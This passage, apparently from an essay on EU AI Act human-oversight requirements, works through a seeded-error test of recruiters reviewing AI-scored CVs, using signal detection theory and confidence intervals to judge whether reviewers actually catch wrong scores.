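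Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn Articles 9 to 15 into a detailed checklist of guiding questions for providers of hiring software. They leave empirical evaluation to future work. They also note that many vendors build their tools on another company's language model and cannot get the technical information they need about it. Such a vendor may not know the tool's limitations well enough to explain them to the recruiter, as Article 14(4)(a) requires, and testing recruiters would not solve this problem.

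### A seeded-error test

Suppose the hiring vendor does run a small test. It plants wrong scores on 20 of 200 CVs, makes sure the other 180 are scored correctly, and gives all 200 to a recruiter.

| | She flags the score | She accepts it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Correct scores | 18 | 162 | 180 |

She flags 12 of the 20 wrong scores, a hit rate of 60 per cent, and 18 of the 180 correct scores, a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent.

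The vendor should not judge the reviewer only by how many answers she got right. She handled 174 of the 200 CVs correctly (87 per cent), but a colleague who accepted everything without reading it would have got 180 right (90 per cent). A pass mark based on accuracy would therefore reward him for not checking.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, separates the two rates. Langer, Baum and Schlicker, whose fairness example Laux and Ruschemeier borrowed, have applied it to human oversight. In this model, every CV arouses some suspicion in the recruiter. Her suspicion varies between CVs but is higher on average when the score is wrong. She flags a score when her suspicion passes a threshold.

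Her ability to tell wrong scores from right ones is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Its symbol is d′ ("d-prime"). If suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups,

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Sixty per cent of the curve lies below 0.25 and 10 per cent lies below −1.28, so d′ = 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53.

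A recruiter who flagged 15 per cent of the CVs at random would also have an override rate of 30 out of 200, but her two rates would be equal on average and her d′ would be about 0. The Polish and Spanish override rates could not provide this information.

The measure also exposes overcorrection. Suppose the vendor adds a stern warning and she now flags 16 of the 20 wrong scores, but also 44 of the 180 correct ones. Her hit rate has risen to 80 per cent and her false-alarm rate to 24 per cent, but her d′ is still 1.53. The warning has lowered her threshold for flagging a score without making her any better at recognising a mistake. A vendor that reported only the higher hit rate would wrongly suggest that her judgement had improved.

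### What 20 wrong scores can certify

The test contained only 20 incorrect scores, so the recruiter could easily have caught 12 by chance if her true hit rate were somewhat lower or higher than 60 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the hit rate, calculated by Wilson's method, which suits small samples, runs from about 39 to 78 per cent. The interval for the false-alarm rate is narrower, about 6 to 15 per cent, because the test contained 180 correct scores. The interval for d′ is roughly 0.9 to 2.1.

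The test shows that she is not approving scores blindly. If she had flagged 30 scores at random, about three of them would have been wrong, and 12 would be almost impossible. The test does not show that she catches at least half of the errors, because the lower end of the interval is 39 per cent.

If the vendor requires the whole interval to lie above 50 per cent, a recruiter has to catch 15 of the 20 to pass. A recruiter with a true hit rate of 60 per cent would manage this only about one time in eight, so the test would fail most such recruiters even though they meet the standard. If the vendor sets the pass mark at ten, a recruiter with a true hit rate of only 40 per cent would pass about one time in four.

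Including more wrong scores makes the estimate more precise but the test longer. With 100 wrong scores and the same hit rate, the interval narrows to about 50 to 69 per cent. At the same mix of right and wrong scores, that takes 1,000 CVs. At two minutes each, the reviewer would need 33 hours instead of just under seven.

Article 14 concerns the system, so the vendor doesn't have to certify each customer's recruiter and can divide the testing among many people. If ten recruiters each reviewed 20 wrong scores, the vendor would have 200 results, and a combined hit rate of 60 per cent would have a confidence interval of about 53 to 67 per cent. That holds only if the recruiters are about equally good at catching errors. If some catch nearly everything and others almost nothing, the interval is wider, and the average doesn't show which recruiters the vendor should worry about.

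A vendor comparing two screens would need about 150 wrong scores for each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 60 to 75 per cent. A large vendor could easily afford this, but a company with five employees might not be able to, which is an argument for shared trials of common features, such as hiding the score until the recruiter has given her own verdict.

Even a large test measures performance only under its own conditions. In this test, 10% of the scores were wrong, compared with 5% (20 of 400) at the chain. If her rates stayed the same, she would catch 12 of the chain's 20 wrong scores and overrule 38 of its 380 correct ones. She would probably catch fewer, though, because errors are rarer at work.

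### When overseers know about the test

A recruiter who knows she is being tested has a reason to read every CV. In the monitoring experiments, people checked more carefully when they expected feedback on their own performance. The 60 per cent may therefore reflect how she performs with full attention, while the chain needs to know how she performs in her normal work. She may also flag more correct scores than usual, because she knows there are mistakes to find.

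AESIA restricts its forced error mode to test environments because a planted error in live use could lead to a real one. This is a sensible precaution for insulin doses, but people in a separate test environment know they are being tested, which weakens the test. The EDPS accepts regular planted anomalies as long as the exercise affects no individuals, and recommends recording how accurately and how fast operators respond.

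Live planting looks feasible for hiring software. The vendor could add invented applicants with wrong scores to the real ones and remove them before anyone drew up the shortlist, so that no real person lost an interview. A facial recognition system would need more care. The software would have to withhold a planted match from stewards until both reviewers had answered, and cancel it if they confirmed it, so that no steward went to anyone's seat.

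The chain could tell its recruiters that it plants errors without telling them when. This is fairer than testing them secretly, and expecting errors may keep them alert, but it can also distort the results. Recruiters may learn to recognise invented CVs by their style and catch those while missing natural mistakes. If the chain disciplines people for missing a planted error, they will protect themselves by flagging more cases, so it has to record false alarms as well as hits. If it plants errors for a month to obtain a good result and then stops, it will have measured only how recruiters work when they expect to be tested, not how they work afterwards.
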